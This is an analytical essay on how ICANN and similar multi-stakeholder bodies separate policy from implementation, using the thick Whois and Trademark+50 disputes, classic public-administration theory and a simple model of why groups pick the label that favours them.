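# Separating policy from implementation in multi-stakeholder governance bodies

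## What policy and implementation mean, and why bodies separate them

Organisations that govern on behalf of many parties usually separate policy, which members make, from implementation, which staff or executives carry out. ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), which coordinates the internet's domain names, works this way, and in the early 2010s it faced a decision that could have been classed as either. It concerned Whois, the public directory of who has registered each domain name. For .com and .net names, the registry (the company that runs the central database) kept only a "thin" record, with technical details and the identity of the registrar, the retailer that had sold the name. The registrar kept the customer's name and contact details. ICANN was negotiating new contracts for both endings and could have required a "thick" record in them, which puts all of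 that data at the registry.

A negotiator could fairly say that a contract clause requiring a registry to keep thick records, which include registrants' contact details, is not policy. Staff negotiate contracts all the time, other registries already kept such records, and anyone with an objection could send it in during a public comment period. A privacy advocate could just as fairly call the clause policy, since it would move the contact details of millions of people into one company's database, possibly under another country's law. David Olive, who ran policy support at ICANN, gave this as one of his examples in ICANN's *Without Effective Implementation, a Policy is Just an Idea…* (2013). He reported that people disagreed about whether such a change needed a new policy process or only public comment, and that many doubted anyone could draw a bright line between policy and implementation.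 The distinction matters because the affected groups write the text in a policy process, while public comment lets everyone speak but leaves the decision to staff or the Board.

ICANN is a multi-stakeholder body, an organisation in which several kinds of affected party, not only governments or only companies, take part in making decisions. Roughly, policy is what such a body decides in order to steer later action, and implementation is putting an adopted policy into effect. These definitions work for most matters but fail on cases like Whois. Knowing who does what at ICANN helps explain why.

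### How ICANN makes policy

The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policy for generic top-level domains, which are endings such as .com and .org rather than country codes such as .fr. Its members are grouped into registries, registrars, commercial users and non-commercial users, and these groups send representatives to a Council that manages the work. Contracts with ICANN bind the registries and registrars, known as "contracted parties", to the GNSO's rules. Outside the GNSO, advisory committees represent governments, individual internet users and security specialists. ICANN's Board of directors makes the final decision. Paid staff help the working groups with research and drafting, and other staff carry out what the Board adopts.

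The GNSO's full procedure is the policy development process, or PDP:

1. The Board, the Council or an advisory committee asks for an issue report. Staff write it, setting out the problem and whether it falls within the GNSO's remit, and the public comments on a draft.
2. The Council votes on whether to start a PDP. (If the Board asked for the report, the PDP starts without a vote.)
3. A working group, open to anyone willing to take part, collects the views of the stakeholder groups and advisory committees and publishes an initial report for comment.
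4. The working group revises its recommendations, records how much agreement each one has, and sends a final report to the Council. "Consensus" here means that most members agree and only a small minority does not.
5. The Council votes and passes the recommendations to the Board.
6. The Board votes. If a supermajority of the Council backed the recommendations, the Board can reject them only when more than two-thirds of the directors find them contrary to the best interests of ICANN or its community.

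After that, according to ICANN's 2013 description, the Board usually hands the implementation plan to staff. A volunteer Implementation Review Team may check that the plan carries out the policy as its makers intended.

A PDP can change what registries and registrars must do without a new negotiation, because their contracts commit them to follow future "consensus policies" on a listed set of topics. In 2013, the GNSO had no other way to do this. It eventually took thick Whois through every step above, and the Board adopted the result in February 2014.

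### The working definitions of 2015

Arguments of this kind multiplied while ICANN was preparing to add hundreds of new domain endings, and in July 2013 the Council set up a working group to address the arguments. *Final Recommendations Report on Policy & Implementation* (Konings, 2015) gives the group's definitions. Policy is a set of decisions or principles "selected to determine and steer present and future actions". Implementation is "the process of putting into effect, carrying out, executing or accomplishing a policy". A stakeholder is any person or organisation with a direct or indirect interest in a possible outcome, a definition that covers almost everyone.

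Both definitions fit the Whois clause. It is policy because it steers present and future actions, since every .com registration from then on would follow it. It is also implementation because it carries out ICANN's existing commitment to an accurate public directory. The definitions include no rule for choosing between them. The same problem arises with any instruction detailed enough to carry out a broad decision, because it will also steer somebody's later conduct.

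The working group also had a narrower term, "GNSO Policy", which covers any recommendation about generic domains that the Board has approved. The term is precise, but it doesn't help decide whether a new issue should be treated as policy, because it identifies only what has already become policy. Someone deciding in 2012 whether thick Whois should go through a PDP would have learned only that it had not done so yet.

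Konings presents the group's definitions as a starting point for its own discussions, and the group never claimed that they would settle hard cases. Alongside them, Konings presents a principle that policy and implementation are not entirely separate phases and need continuous dialogue between the people on each side. The group eventually focused on procedures for disputed issues, whether people called them policy or implementation.

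ICANN also used the word "policy" in too many senses. Besides formal policies, it listed "operational policies", such as its rules on conflicts of interest, which do not need a PDP, and "little p" policies, which are really procedures, such as the 30 days of public comment before a change to the bylaws. Stéphane Van Gelder, a former chair of the GNSO Council, saw the list as a symptom of too much complexity in *Policy versus implementation… shouldn't that be complexity versus simplification?* (2013). He thought that if staff needed eight pages to explain what "policy" meant, ICANN should simplify its processes until nobody had to make such fine distinctions. That would remove some of the confusion, but it would not have helped with Whois, where people understood the categories well enough and disagreed about which one the clause belonged in.

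### The case for keeping them apart

The argument for separation is much older than ICANN. Woodrow Wilson, then an academic, set out what became its standard American form in *The Study of Administration* (1887). Political parties at the time handed out government jobs as rewards, and Wilson wanted a trained civil service that they could not meddle with. He drew the line between "general plans and special means". For example, a law that imposes a tax is a general plan, while assessing and collecting the tax is administration.

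Wilson gives two main reasons for leaving the means to officials. The first is their skill. "Self-government does not consist in having a hand in everything", he writes, and he compares the official to a cook, whom the household must trust with the fires and the ovens. He calls public criticism of daily details "a clumsy nuisance", but thinks criticism indispensable when it bears on the larger direction of policy. The second reason, which he presses harder, is accountability. He argues that the public can watch a single head of department who has wide discretion, but can't tell whom to blame when power is divided among many people. Wilson also argues that democracies find it harder than monarchies to organise their administration, because a king can act on a single opinion, while a sovereign people has many opinions and moves only by compromise. The same reasoning suggests why a large membership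 would be slow to settle details.

For Wilson, officials' wide discretion is legitimate because they do not choose the ends. Statesmen who answer directly to public opinion make the policy, and good behaviour for an official means "steady, hearty allegiance" to it.

If one accepts all that, an identifiable expert should have room to choose the means once a legitimate body has fixed the ends. But the argument gives no way to tell ends from means in a disputed case, and Wilson knew this. He admits that any line between administrative and other functions runs "up hill and down dale" through exceptions until most people lose sight of it. He also thinks that administrators have, and should have, a will of their own in choosing how to do their work.

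The argument also changes when it is applied to a body like ICANN instead of a state. Wilson could rely on voters to remove the statesmen. ICANN has no such voters, and its claim to set rules for everyone's domain names rests largely on affected groups having taken part in writing them. This strengthens the case for reserving broad choices to the members, since little else makes those choices legitimate. It also weakens the case for wide staff discretion, because outsiders who dislike what the staff did can't vote anyone out.

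Frank Goodnow (1900), in *Politics and Administration*, made the distinction more abstract and more careful. He argued that every government expresses the will of the state, a function he called politics, and executes that will, a function he called administration. But he denied that any government had ever given the function of expression exclusively to one organ. Executives usually fill in the details of the state's will by making regulations, and legislatures usually keep some control over execution. *The politics of the politics-administration dichotomy* uses Rosser and Mavrot's definition of a dichotomy as a distinction between two mutually exclusive and opposed parts. By that definition, Goodnow described a dichotomy of functions but not of institutions.

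He proposes instead a rule of conformity, under which the executive may fill in details so long as they agree with the general principles that the expressing body laid down. This is very close to the job ICANN later gave its review teams. The rule shifts the dispute to whether a detail conforms, but doesn't end it.

Goodnow also describes what happens when a legislature tries to do without executive discretion. American state legislatures had little supervision over the officers who carried out their laws, so a legislature that disliked the results could only write longer laws and hope that the courts would enforce them. Responsibility became too diffuse to be effective. Political parties, working outside the formal system, supplied the coordination it lacked by picking both the legislators and the officers. A membership that distrusts its staff may be similarly tempted to write recommendations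 so detailed that they leave no discretion in implementation. Goodnow also worried that a party that controls the offices can use them to thwart the popular will. Keeping politics out of administration therefore protects the people who make policy as well as the people who carry it out.

### The case against a clean line

Herbert Simon begins the first chapter of *Administrative Behavior* (1947) by noting that people usually discuss administration as the art of "getting things done". He wanted them to examine the decisions that precede action. Administrators constantly make decisions, so a scheme in which politicians decide and officials act cannot be right. In *The politics-administration dichotomy* (2010), Patrick Overeem records Simon's complaint that Goodnow came "perilously close" to that scheme. The complaint seems a little unfair, given what Goodnow says about executives filling in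 details.

Simon instead distinguishes fact from value. Evidence could in principle show a factual claim to be true or false, but it cannot settle a value claim, which is about what is worth wanting. Nearly every decision involves both, and the contract clause combines answers to both kinds of question. Whether thick records would make Whois more reliable and how much it would cost to move the data are factual questions. How much privacy to give up so that police and trademark owners can find a registrant more easily is a question of value.

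It therefore makes sense to sort the parts of a decision rather than the whole. This does not divide the work cleanly, and Simon did not claim it did. He thought the choice between legislature and administrator should depend on how much of a question was value and how much was fact, and on how controversial the facts were. Controversy matters because when experts disagree about the facts, whoever picks the expert can come close to deciding the question.

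Other critics denied that any decision is inherently policy or administration. Overeem traces this view to Luther Gulick, who argued in 1933 that whether an act counts as political depends on the institutions and values of the time and place. Paul Appleby went further in 1949, arguing that officials at each level of a hierarchy use "policy" for whatever is decided at their own level or above, and "administration" for whatever they can leave to a lower level. As an issue becomes more controversial, it moves up the hierarchy and more people call it policy. This describes how people use the words, but leaves open whether some decisions should go to the top before they become controversial.

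*Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, examines how a federal programme was carried out in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US government agency, promised about $23 million for public works, including an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. The projects were supposed to create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed Black residents. Three years later the agency had spent about $3 million, although nobody of importance had opposed the goal. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points and 70 separate agreements that the programme needed to go ahead. If each agreement independently had a 99% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be only about 49% (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). At 95% each, it would be about 3%.

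The calculation is crude because it treats the chances of each agreement as independent. Real negotiators try again after a refusal, and one agreement often brings others with it. Oakland is also a single case, which the writers picked because it had gone wrong. But their main lesson does not depend on the calculation. They argue that a policy is badly made if it ignores the steps for carrying it out, so the people who design it cannot treat those steps as someone else's responsibility. Each time a body sends a detail back to its members, it adds another agreement that can fail, so the count of agreements weighs against involving everyone throughout, although people sometimes read the lesson as an argument for doing so.

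Overeem has a reply to much of this criticism. Wilson and Goodnow, he says, were prescribing how government should work, and evidence that officials in fact shape policy cannot refute a prescription. At most it shows that people are breaking the rule. He also thinks the evidence is more mixed than the critics suggest. Research since the 1970s, mostly surveys of and interviews with politicians and senior officials, does find officials heavily involved in policy. It also finds that the two groups still see their roles quite differently. (Interviews of this kind are better at recording what people think their role is than what they do all day.)

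The reply works for Overeem's main concern, the distinction between politics and administration, because a civil servant can help write a bill and still stay out of party politics. It works much less well for the distinction between policy and administration. Overeem concedes that this second dichotomy becomes "seriously problematic" where officials take a growing part in formulating policy. Bodies like ICANN separate policy from implementation, so they rely on the version that Overeem, the distinction's best recent defender, makes little effort to defend.

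In 1985, James Svara tried to rebuild the distinction with four levels instead of two. He was writing about American cities where an elected council hires a professional manager, and he found that the council dominated at one end and the manager at the other, with a good deal of sharing in between. The right-hand column applies his levels to Whois.

| Level | What it covers | Who leads in the city | Whois equivalent |
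|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Purpose and scope of the organisation | Council | Whether to have a public directory |
| Policy | Which programmes to run, how to spend money | Shared | Which data the directory holds, and who keeps it |
| Administration | Specific rules and procedures for running a programme | Shared | Timetable and format for moving the records |
| Management | Staff, equipment, information | Manager | Who on the staff runs the project |

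This division is better than the two-part one. It explains why the old distinction has survived so much criticism, since that distinction is roughly true in the top and bottom rows, and it shows where disputes will arise. Thick Whois sits in the second row, and the timetable in the third could easily become a policy question if moving quickly meant breaking a privacy law. Svara sensibly gives both sides a proper role in those rows, but does not say whose view prevails when they disagree. A city also has a single elected council that can overrule or dismiss its manager, whereas a multi-stakeholder body has several groups with opposed interests, which may not agree on what the staff did wrong.

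### Terms from frontier AI

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems face the same problem of separating policy from implementation, but they use different terms. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Releasing it means making it available outside the company, to everyone or to a few selected customers. A safeguard is a measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as restricted access, filters against misuse, or protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). A safety framework is a developer's published rules on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, for instance at breaking into computer networks, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Choosing the threshold looks like policy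 and testing a model against it looks like implementation, but the distinction is less clear when a test result is ambiguous and somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

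## Why groups choose the label that favours them

In ICANN's dispute over a proposal known as Trademark+50, most of the groups involved picked the label that suited them. The proposal was a small one that would warn more of the people who tried to register a domain name resembling somebody's trademark. People disagreed about its merits, but they spent much of eight months arguing about whether it was policy or implementation, because the answer would largely decide whether it went ahead. A committee acting for ICANN's Board closed the dispute in July 2013, about two weeks before the GNSO Council set up its working group on policy and implementation.

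### The dispute over Trademark+50

In *The True Historie of Trademark+50 and the Deathe of the GNSO* (2013), the trade journalist Kevin Murphy writes that the GNSO had only one firm policy on trademarks in new domain endings, a single sentence. The Board adopted it in 2008: "Strings must not infringe the existing legal rights of others", provided that those rights are recognised under generally accepted principles of international law. A string is the text of a name. The GNSO's examples of such rights included both trademarks and freedom of expression, so each side could later appeal to the same sentence. The policy did not specify how to protect those rights.

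Two groups worked on that in 2009. Trademark specialists formed the Implementation Recommendation Team at the Board's request, and the Council created the Special Trademark Issues team, with 20 members from all parts of the GNSO. Their work led to the Trademark Clearinghouse, a central database of verified trademarks that supports two services. Trademark owners can register their names during a "sunrise" period before a new ending goes on general sale. For the first 60 days of general sale, anyone who tries to register a name that matches a trademark in the database sees a "Claims" notice and must acknowledge it before continuing. If they complete the registration, the trademark owner also gets a notice.

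Both groups limited the database to exact matches, which excluded plurals and longer names that contained the trademark. ICANN put this rule in the Applicant Guidebook, its rulebook for companies applying to run new domain endings.

In October 2012 two GNSO member groups, the Intellectual Property Constituency and the Business Constituency, asked for stronger trademark protection. That November Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's new chief executive, called invitation-only meetings in Brussels and Los Angeles. *Brussels Mandate Community Developed TMCH Gains Ascendancy* (2012), an article on the industry website CircleID, describes the first meeting as limited to implementing the Clearinghouse and excluding wider policy questions about trademark protection. For the second, Chehadé (2012) announced a strict focus on "implementation versus policy issues". Anyone who wanted a proposal discussed therefore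 had a reason to call it implementation before the talks began. Murphy later listened to 20 hours of recordings from Los Angeles and thought that everyone there had acted in good faith, though only one non-commercial participant remained by the end.

The talks produced a "strawman", a draft for others to criticise, with four elements:

1. Registries would announce their sunrise dates at least 30 days ahead.
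2. Claims notices would run for 90 days instead of 60.
3. Trademark owners could pay for a further 6 to 12 months of less detailed notices, called "Claims 2".
4. Owners could attach up to 50 extra names to each trademark record, if a court or arbitration panel had already found that somebody had abused those names.

The fourth element is Trademark+50. In Murphy's example, Guinness, which had won guinness-sucks.com in arbitration, could add "guinness-sucks" to its record. Anyone who later tried to register guinness-sucks.beer would see a warning but could still go ahead. The two constituencies also wanted a "Limited Preventative Registration", which would let an owner reserve its trademark across the new endings without using the names, but the Los Angeles group left this out of the strawman.

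ICANN's staff at first treated Trademark+50 as a question for the members. In a paper of late November they wrote that it "can be considered a policy matter" and that it needed the Council's guidance, because people had argued so much about the database's scope in 2009. Chehadé repeated the sentence on his blog, and in December he asked the Council for "policy guidance". In January he told a meeting of registries and registrars that he had made "one big mistake" in the talks, because he had not understood that the trademark owners were trying a second time to get what they wanted. The GNSO Council (2013) replied on 28 February. A majority thought that the change would expand the scope of trademarks and was therefore policy.

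Three weeks later staff reversed their position. ICANN's *Memorandum on the Trademark Clearinghouse "Strawman Solution"*, dated 20 March 2013, called Trademark+50 "a reasonable add-on to an existing service" and announced that staff would go ahead with it. The table compares the staff's decisions with the Council's advice and the views of the Non-Commercial Stakeholders Group (NCSG), which represents civil society organisations and individual users. NCSG (2013) had reviewed each proposal in January.

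| Proposal | Non-commercial group, January | Council, February | Staff, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day sunrise notice | Arguably implementation | Implementation | Adopted as implementation |
| 90-day Claims period | A significant change; objected | No objection to treating it as implementation | Adopted as implementation |
| Claims 2 | Policy | Policy | Not adopted for now |
| Trademark+50 | Policy | Policy | Adopted as implementation |
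| Limited Preventative Registration | Policy | Policy | Left to policy work |

Staff went against the Council only on Trademark+50. They reasoned that the Clearinghouse would not have to judge anything, because the extra names came from rulings other people had already made, and that a notice neither blocks a registration nor gives the trademark owner priority. These are fair reasons to think the change modest, but staff did not explain what had been wrong with their own view in November.

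### The reconsideration request

On 19 April NCSG asked the Board to overturn the decision. ICANN's reconsideration procedure lets anyone harmed by a staff action ask for a review if the action contradicted established policy. NCSG's *Reconsideration Review Request* (2013) lists four occasions when staff, Chehadé or the Council described the matter as policy. NCSG also argued that ICANN had skipped the steps its bylaws require before the Board departs from the Council's recommendations. The Board must give its reasons in writing, discuss them with the Council, and let the Council answer with a revised recommendation.

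The Board Governance Committee advised against the request on 16 May. In ICANN's *Recommendation of the Board Governance Committee* (2013), the outcome depended on whether staff had created new policy, which would make NCSG right, or implemented existing policy, which would leave nothing to reconsider. The committee concluded that staff had implemented the 2008 sentence, which it regarded as the only policy connected with the Clearinghouse. The exact-match rule came from the Guidebook, which the committee did not count as policy, so in its view staff had not changed a policy by departing from the rule. The committee also found that no rule required staff or the Board to consult the Council before acting against a position the Council had stated outside a PDP, as it had in its letter.

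The committee was less convincing when it tried to explain away ICANN's earlier statements. It wrote that the phrase "can be considered a policy matter" merely reflected the views of some community members. But the staff's *Report of Public Comments* (2013), published on the day of the decision, described it as ICANN's own early analysis. The committee also dismissed the request for "policy guidance" as "inartful" wording. Murphy thought the whole document read like an attempt to find reasons for a decision already taken.

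This version lasted less than six weeks. Jeff Neuman, who represented registries on the Council, complained that it could undermine ICANN's bottom-up model, and the Council asked the committee to reconsider some of the language, though not the conclusion. On 25 June the committee replaced it with ICANN's *Revised Recommendation of the Board Governance Committee (BGC)* (2013), which dropped both passages about ICANN's earlier statements and stressed that consultation also matters during implementation, but kept the outcome. ICANN's *Reconsideration Request 13-3, Noncommercial Users Stakeholders Group* (2013) records the final decision of 2 July, when the committee in charge of the new domain endings adopted the revised text on the Board's behalf.

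In the revised text the committee also told the GNSO that it was free to start a PDP and overturn the change. This was true, but less of a concession than it sounds. By treating Trademark+50 as implementation rather than policy, staff had shifted the burden of securing a PDP from its supporters to its opponents.

### The arguments on each side

The Intellectual Property Constituency called the strawman a set of "incremental, minor changes". Cybersquatters, who register other people's trademarks to profit from them, also use names that don't exactly match a trademark, so a database limited to exact matches will miss many of them. Trademark+50 would cover only names that a neutral third party had already ruled on, and would produce only a notice. The constituency said this created no new trademark rights, and that including the names was more consistent with existing rights than leaving them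 out.

The constituency also argued from precedent. None of the existing protections had gone through a PDP, and ICANN had repeatedly changed the Guidebook without one. For example, the Guidebook ruled out ordering applications at random, but ICANN held a random draw to order them in December 2012. According to the constituency, the people now demanding a PDP had not objected. ICANN had also warned applicants in 2011 that it might make material changes to the Guidebook after a public comment period.

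Registries, registrars and the companies applying for new domain endings mostly argued about the burden the changes would put on them. Registrars expected to pay for answering customers confused or frightened by the notices. The New TLD Applicant Group, representing the applicants for 987 proposed endings, said that the changes would significantly affect its members and that ICANN should get their support first. Its members had relied on the published Guidebook when they applied, and ICANN was now proposing to change it. ICANN staff replied that registrars might get some additional questions but should already have customer support in place for the Claims notices.

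NCSG objected that a ruling against one person is little evidence against the next. Under the arbitration procedure, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), a trademark owner has to show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant acted in bad faith. Only the first test depends mainly on the name. Adding a "v" to Enom, the name of a registrar, gives "venom", which somebody could want for many innocent reasons. NCSG also feared that a person who went ahead with a registration after acknowledging a notice might look like a knowing infringer in court, which can mean heavier penalties in some countries, and that people who couldn't afford a lawyer would give up names they had every right to use.

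NCSG overstated some of this. It calculated that Apple, with 28 international registrations of its name and 50 additions for each, could put 1,400 variations in the database. That is the maximum, and Apple would need rulings on the names to come close to it. NCSG also wrote that fewer names would be left to sell, but a notice does not stop a name from being sold.

NCSG was right on the main point, and staff did not address it. Staff said that every added name would already have met all three parts of the UDRP test. But that case would have been about an earlier registrant's interests and conduct, and the notice would go to someone else. Exact-match notices have the same defect, though, since many people have a good reason to register an ordinary word that is also a trademark. NCSG had complained about those notices too. Trademark+50 extended an existing problem to more names, and one can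 reasonably describe that either as a small addition to a service or as a wider reach for trademarks.

The argument from precedent is stronger, but it doesn't go as far as the trademark owners wanted. If a rule never went through a PDP, it is hard to see why amending it should require one, but it doesn't follow that staff could amend it alone. A team drawn from the whole GNSO had produced the exact-match rule. According to NCSG's *ICANN Board-Staff Violation of Corporate Bylaws by Imposing TM+50 Policy on GNSO* (2013), a bylaws complaint made that November, the Council had approved the team's report unanimously. The Intellectual Property Constituency itself allowed that there might be a middle category of "significant implementation", on which the Board should consult the Council without a full PDP. ICANN did consult the Council in this case, but then did the opposite of what the majority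 advised.

### What each label brought

Murphy compares the policy route to legislation and the implementation route to an executive decision. He expected a policy development process (PDP) to take months or years, and staff normally had 45 days just to draft the report that opens one. By contrast, staff published the strawman for comment on 30 November 2012 and made their decision 110 days later, on 20 March 2013.

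The routes also give power to different people. Murphy reports that registries and registrars tended to vote as a bloc and had an effective veto over GNSO policy, so many others regarded the policy label as "a death sentence" for anything they wanted done. Nobody outside ICANN had a vote on the implementation route. Staff weighed the comments and announced a result, and they were free to give the Council's letter only as much weight as they thought it deserved. If the Council had reached the same view by a supermajority in a PDP, rejecting it would have required more than two-thirds of the Board.

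When the Board committee turned down NCSG's request, the Association of National Advertisers called the decision good news in *ICANN Rejects Reconsideration Request Regarding "Strawman"* and explained that a finding of new policy would have meant another consensus process.

### A small model of the incentive

The working group's charter, which Konings reprints, includes the question of how ICANN might avoid this behaviour, which it calls "the current morass of outcome-derived labeling". In such labeling, someone calls an issue policy because of the consequences attached to the word. A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows why the behaviour is so hard to avoid.

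Suppose a group values a proposal at V, which is positive if the group wants it and negative if it doesn't. If nobody adopts the proposal, the group gets nothing. The policy route adopts it with probability p and the implementation route with probability q. The group can then expect pV from the first and qV from the second, so getting the implementation label is worth

(q − p)V.

Suppose a proposal's chance of adoption is p = 0.1 by the policy route, where some members can block it, and q = 0.8 by the implementation route. The value of the implementation label to a group is then (q − p)V. For a trademark owner with V = +10, this is 0.7 × 10 = +7, and for a registrar with V = −10, it is −7. They will want opposite labels even if they have the same information about the proposal and predict the same effects. The formula has no term for whether the proposal is really policy or implementation.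 If p and q are equal, the label is worth nothing to either of them, however strongly they feel about the proposal.

Delay adds to the incentive. Claims notices cover only the opening months of each new ending, so a rule that arrives later is no use for that ending. The Intellectual Property Constituency expected more than 1,400 sunrise periods over the following year, and ICANN hoped to approve the first endings on 23 April 2013. A PDP that began in March could easily have finished after many endings had opened. If the policy route preserves a share s of the proposal's effect and the implementation route preserves all of it, the label is worth (q − sp)V.

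| Assumptions | Worth to a supporter (V = +10) | Worth to an opponent (V = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0.8, no delay | +7 | −7 |
| p = 0.1, q = 0.8, half the effect lost (s = 0.5) | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| p = q = 0.8, no delay | 0 | 0 |
| p = q = 0.8, half the effect lost (s = 0.5) | +4 | −4 |

Delay makes little difference when the proposal would probably fail on the policy route anyway, but it matters much more when both routes are likely to end in adoption. An opponent who expects to lose still gains from the policy label, because it postpones adoption.

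The charter also includes a question about what would happen if ICANN changed the consequences attached to each kind of policy. In the model, people have less reason to fight over a label as q and sp get closer together, and the procedures that ICANN later created for disputed issues can be read partly as an attempt to narrow that gap. But making implementation slower and easier to block would delay many details that nobody disputes, while making policy quicker and harder to block would take protection away from the companies that policies bind.

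### How well the model fits

In January 2013, after about 85 public comments on the strawman, the journalist Murphy described a running joke at ICANN that people call something policy if they don't want it and implementation if they do. He wrote that every comment that addressed whether the strawman was policy or implementation fitted the joke. This is his reading rather than a count, but the main groups' positions support it.

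Opposition and the policy label would also go together if everyone chose labels sincerely, without regard to their consequences. Someone who believes that Trademark+50 gives trademark owners new rights has a reason to oppose it and, separately, a reason to think it is policy. Someone who sees it as a minor adjustment has little reason to object and no reason to want a PDP. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases where a group's interest favours one label but its stated view of the categories favours the other.

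The applicants' group and the trademark owners both stretched the categories in the direction the model predicts. The applicants' group told ICANN that there could be "no doubt" the strawman changed policy, yet it seemed content for ICANN to impose the 30-day sunrise notice, which many applicants planned to give anyway. Murphy pointed out that the notice arguably met the group's own definition of policy. The trademark owners classed everything they had asked for as implementation. Staff accepted their argument about Trademark+50 but regarded the Limited Preventative Registration as a new process that needed policy work.

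The Los Angeles discussions fit less well. By Murphy's account, participants broadly agreed that both the 30-day notice and the longer Claims period were implementation. Agreement on the notice is easy to explain, since a group that hardly minds a proposal gains little from the label (V is close to zero). Agreement on the Claims period is harder to explain, because some commenters later warned that registries and registrars had built their systems around 60 days and might have to change them, so at least some people in the industry had a reason to resist. CircleID's *ICANN's 11th Hour Domain Name Trademark Policy Negotiations* (2012), written from the non-commercial side, took the same position that November and said that an insubstantial extension would not need a PDP.

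The agreement broke down during the comment period. The applicants said the whole strawman was policy, and NCSG objected to the 90 days of notices because a longer period would expose more people to claims of knowing infringement. People may have been more candid in the closed meetings, or they may have conceded small points there in the hope of winning larger ones. They may also have thought harder about the details afterwards. The people who objected may not have been the ones who had agreed, because the applicants' group represented many companies that had not been at the meetings.

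A commentator on CircleID, who had spent a decade running a registrar for large brands, is a clearer exception. He thought most of the proposals would help trademark owners a lot, but he still wanted them to go through the full policy process. Under the model as it stands, he should have wanted the opposite. He argued that those who bypassed the process this time would regret it in a later dispute, when they needed others to respect it. Murphy suspected something similar of the registries, who seemed less worried about Trademark+50 than about ICANN forcing it through, at a time when ICANN also wanted the right to amend their contracts unilaterally.

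Both cases would fit if the formula included a term for the value of a precedent. But it is difficult to measure how much a group cares about precedent, and if that number could be chosen freely, the model could explain any position. It is probably better to say that the model describes a strong pull on people who are thinking about a single dispute, and that some people are thinking about more than one.

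The model also assumes that the label comes first and determines the outcome. At ICANN, staff announced both in the same memo. They may have concluded that Trademark+50 was implementation and therefore adopted it, or they may have decided to adopt it and then called it implementation because they needed that label to proceed. Murphy plainly suspected the second, but the published documents are consistent with either.

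Even if the model is right about why people argued as they did, their arguments could still be correct. The trademark owners had a great deal to gain from saying that the Guidebook's protections had never been through a PDP, and they were right. NCSG wanted to stop Trademark+50 altogether, and it was right that the UDRP judges a registrant's conduct as well as a name. Both sides had motives, so pointing to motives doesn't favour either.

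A group's motives affect how much others can learn from its bare assertion. If a group would call a proposal policy whether or not it was, listeners learn nothing from the label and can consider only the group's reasons. A concession is more informative. When registrars and non-commercial users accept that a longer Claims period is implementation, even though that label makes it easier for their opponents to get what they want, they are probably reporting what they think the word means.

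## Tests for telling policy from implementation

While the strawman was still awaiting a decision, ICANN's staff asked the members how to classify such changes in general. Olive sent the GNSO Council a staff paper, *Policy versus Implementation Draft Framework for Discussion*, on 8 January 2013, and ICANN took public comments on it from 31 January to 14 March. Nine organisations and one individual made eleven submissions, which Konings (2013) summarised in *Policy vs. Implementation*. Her summary appeared on 25 March, five days after staff announced that Trademark+50 was implementation.

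The staff paper, the comments and the working group's final report of 2015 contain five usable tests between them.

### The five tests

The most popular test was whether a change creates new obligations. The staff paper, as quoted in Corwin's *What's ICANN Policy and What's just Implementation?*, treated a change as implementation by default "unless the objective is to create new obligations on existing parties". According to Konings, the registrars, the Business Constituency and the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain name investors, also thought new obligations were enough to make a proposal policy. The test suits the PDP, whose special power is to bind companies that might not otherwise agree. It also seems fair, since people should hear about a new duty and have a chance to object before anyone imposes it.

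Taken literally, though, the test turns almost every detail into policy, because somebody has to carry the detail out. Metalitz (2013), in *Reply Comments of Intellectual Property Constituency*, called that standard "unrealistic" as long as an average PDP took years, and wanted it to cover only "material" obligations. Corwin, counsel to the Internet Commerce Association, thought staff had only registries and registrars in mind, and he wanted a change to count as policy if it materially altered the rights of people who register names. He also wanted the test to cover a change's result as well as its objective, which is sensible because a proposer can nearly always name some other objective.

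The registrars also suggested that matters "in the direct control of ICANN or its contracting parties" should normally be implementation. This would leave operations to the people who run the systems. But registries and registrars directly control most of what ICANN might ask of them, including which records they keep, so thick Whois would have been implementation too. The suggestion also conflicts with the registrars' own view of obligations, because a duty to announce a date in advance is a new obligation even though announcing the date is entirely within the registry's control.

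An earlier attempt at ICANN had a similar fault. In December 2010, a review team on accountability recommended that the Board clarify by June 2011 which issues belonged in the policy process. NCSG's *Comment on Policy & Implementation* describes an answer that essentially treated an issue as policy if a supporting organisation such as the GNSO did the work, and as implementation if the Board or staff did it. Nobody can use that rule to decide who should do the work, because it depends on who does it.

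By 2015 the working group's main test was whether a change affected the intent of the policy recommendations. Under the final report by Konings, staff may make changes such as administrative updates, error corrections and adjustments to process details, as long as they do so openly and preserve that intent. Staff must tell the Council about any material change that affects the intent, and the Council or a body it names then reviews the change. In 2013 Valideus, a domain-name consultancy, had proposed a related test, under which a PDP should start only after a considered analysis found the existing policy no longer fit for purpose.

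The intent test is close to Goodnow's rule that details must conform to the general principles. Its advantage is that it focuses on what the members adopted, while the obligations test covers only what the change requires. But members of a working group may support a compromise for opposite reasons, and then they share no intent beyond its wording. Policies can also conflict. NCSG pointed out that the first principle of the new domain programme was that new domain endings should be introduced in an "orderly, timely and predictable way". A late change to trademark protection could serve the trademark policy and still break that principle.

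The working group also wanted a way to flag unanticipated outcomes that "may significantly impact the community". Its examples were new obligations and substantive changes to privacy, accessibility, rights protections, costs or risks. A flow chart at the end of the 2013 staff paper had used a similar criterion, but in it a substantial effect on registries, registrars or internet users led only to public consultation. Corwin thought this too restrictive, because a change with a substantial effect could never reach the policy process that way.

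People mostly care about effects, so a test based on them is hard to dismiss. But some decisions have very large effects because they carry out a policy exactly as written. For example, opening hundreds of new domain endings changed the whole industry, and the GNSO had already recommended doing it. The test also depends on a forecast, often made by people with an interest in the answer.

Staff raised duration, the remaining possible test, as a question for discussion. They contrasted formal "P"olicies, which they called everlasting, with little "p"olicies that meet a particular need and can change with circumstances. Their example of a little "p"olicy was the response to Conficker, a computer worm that used large numbers of domain names to fetch its instructions. The registries and FairWinds, another consultancy, agreed that such measures should change or end when circumstances change.

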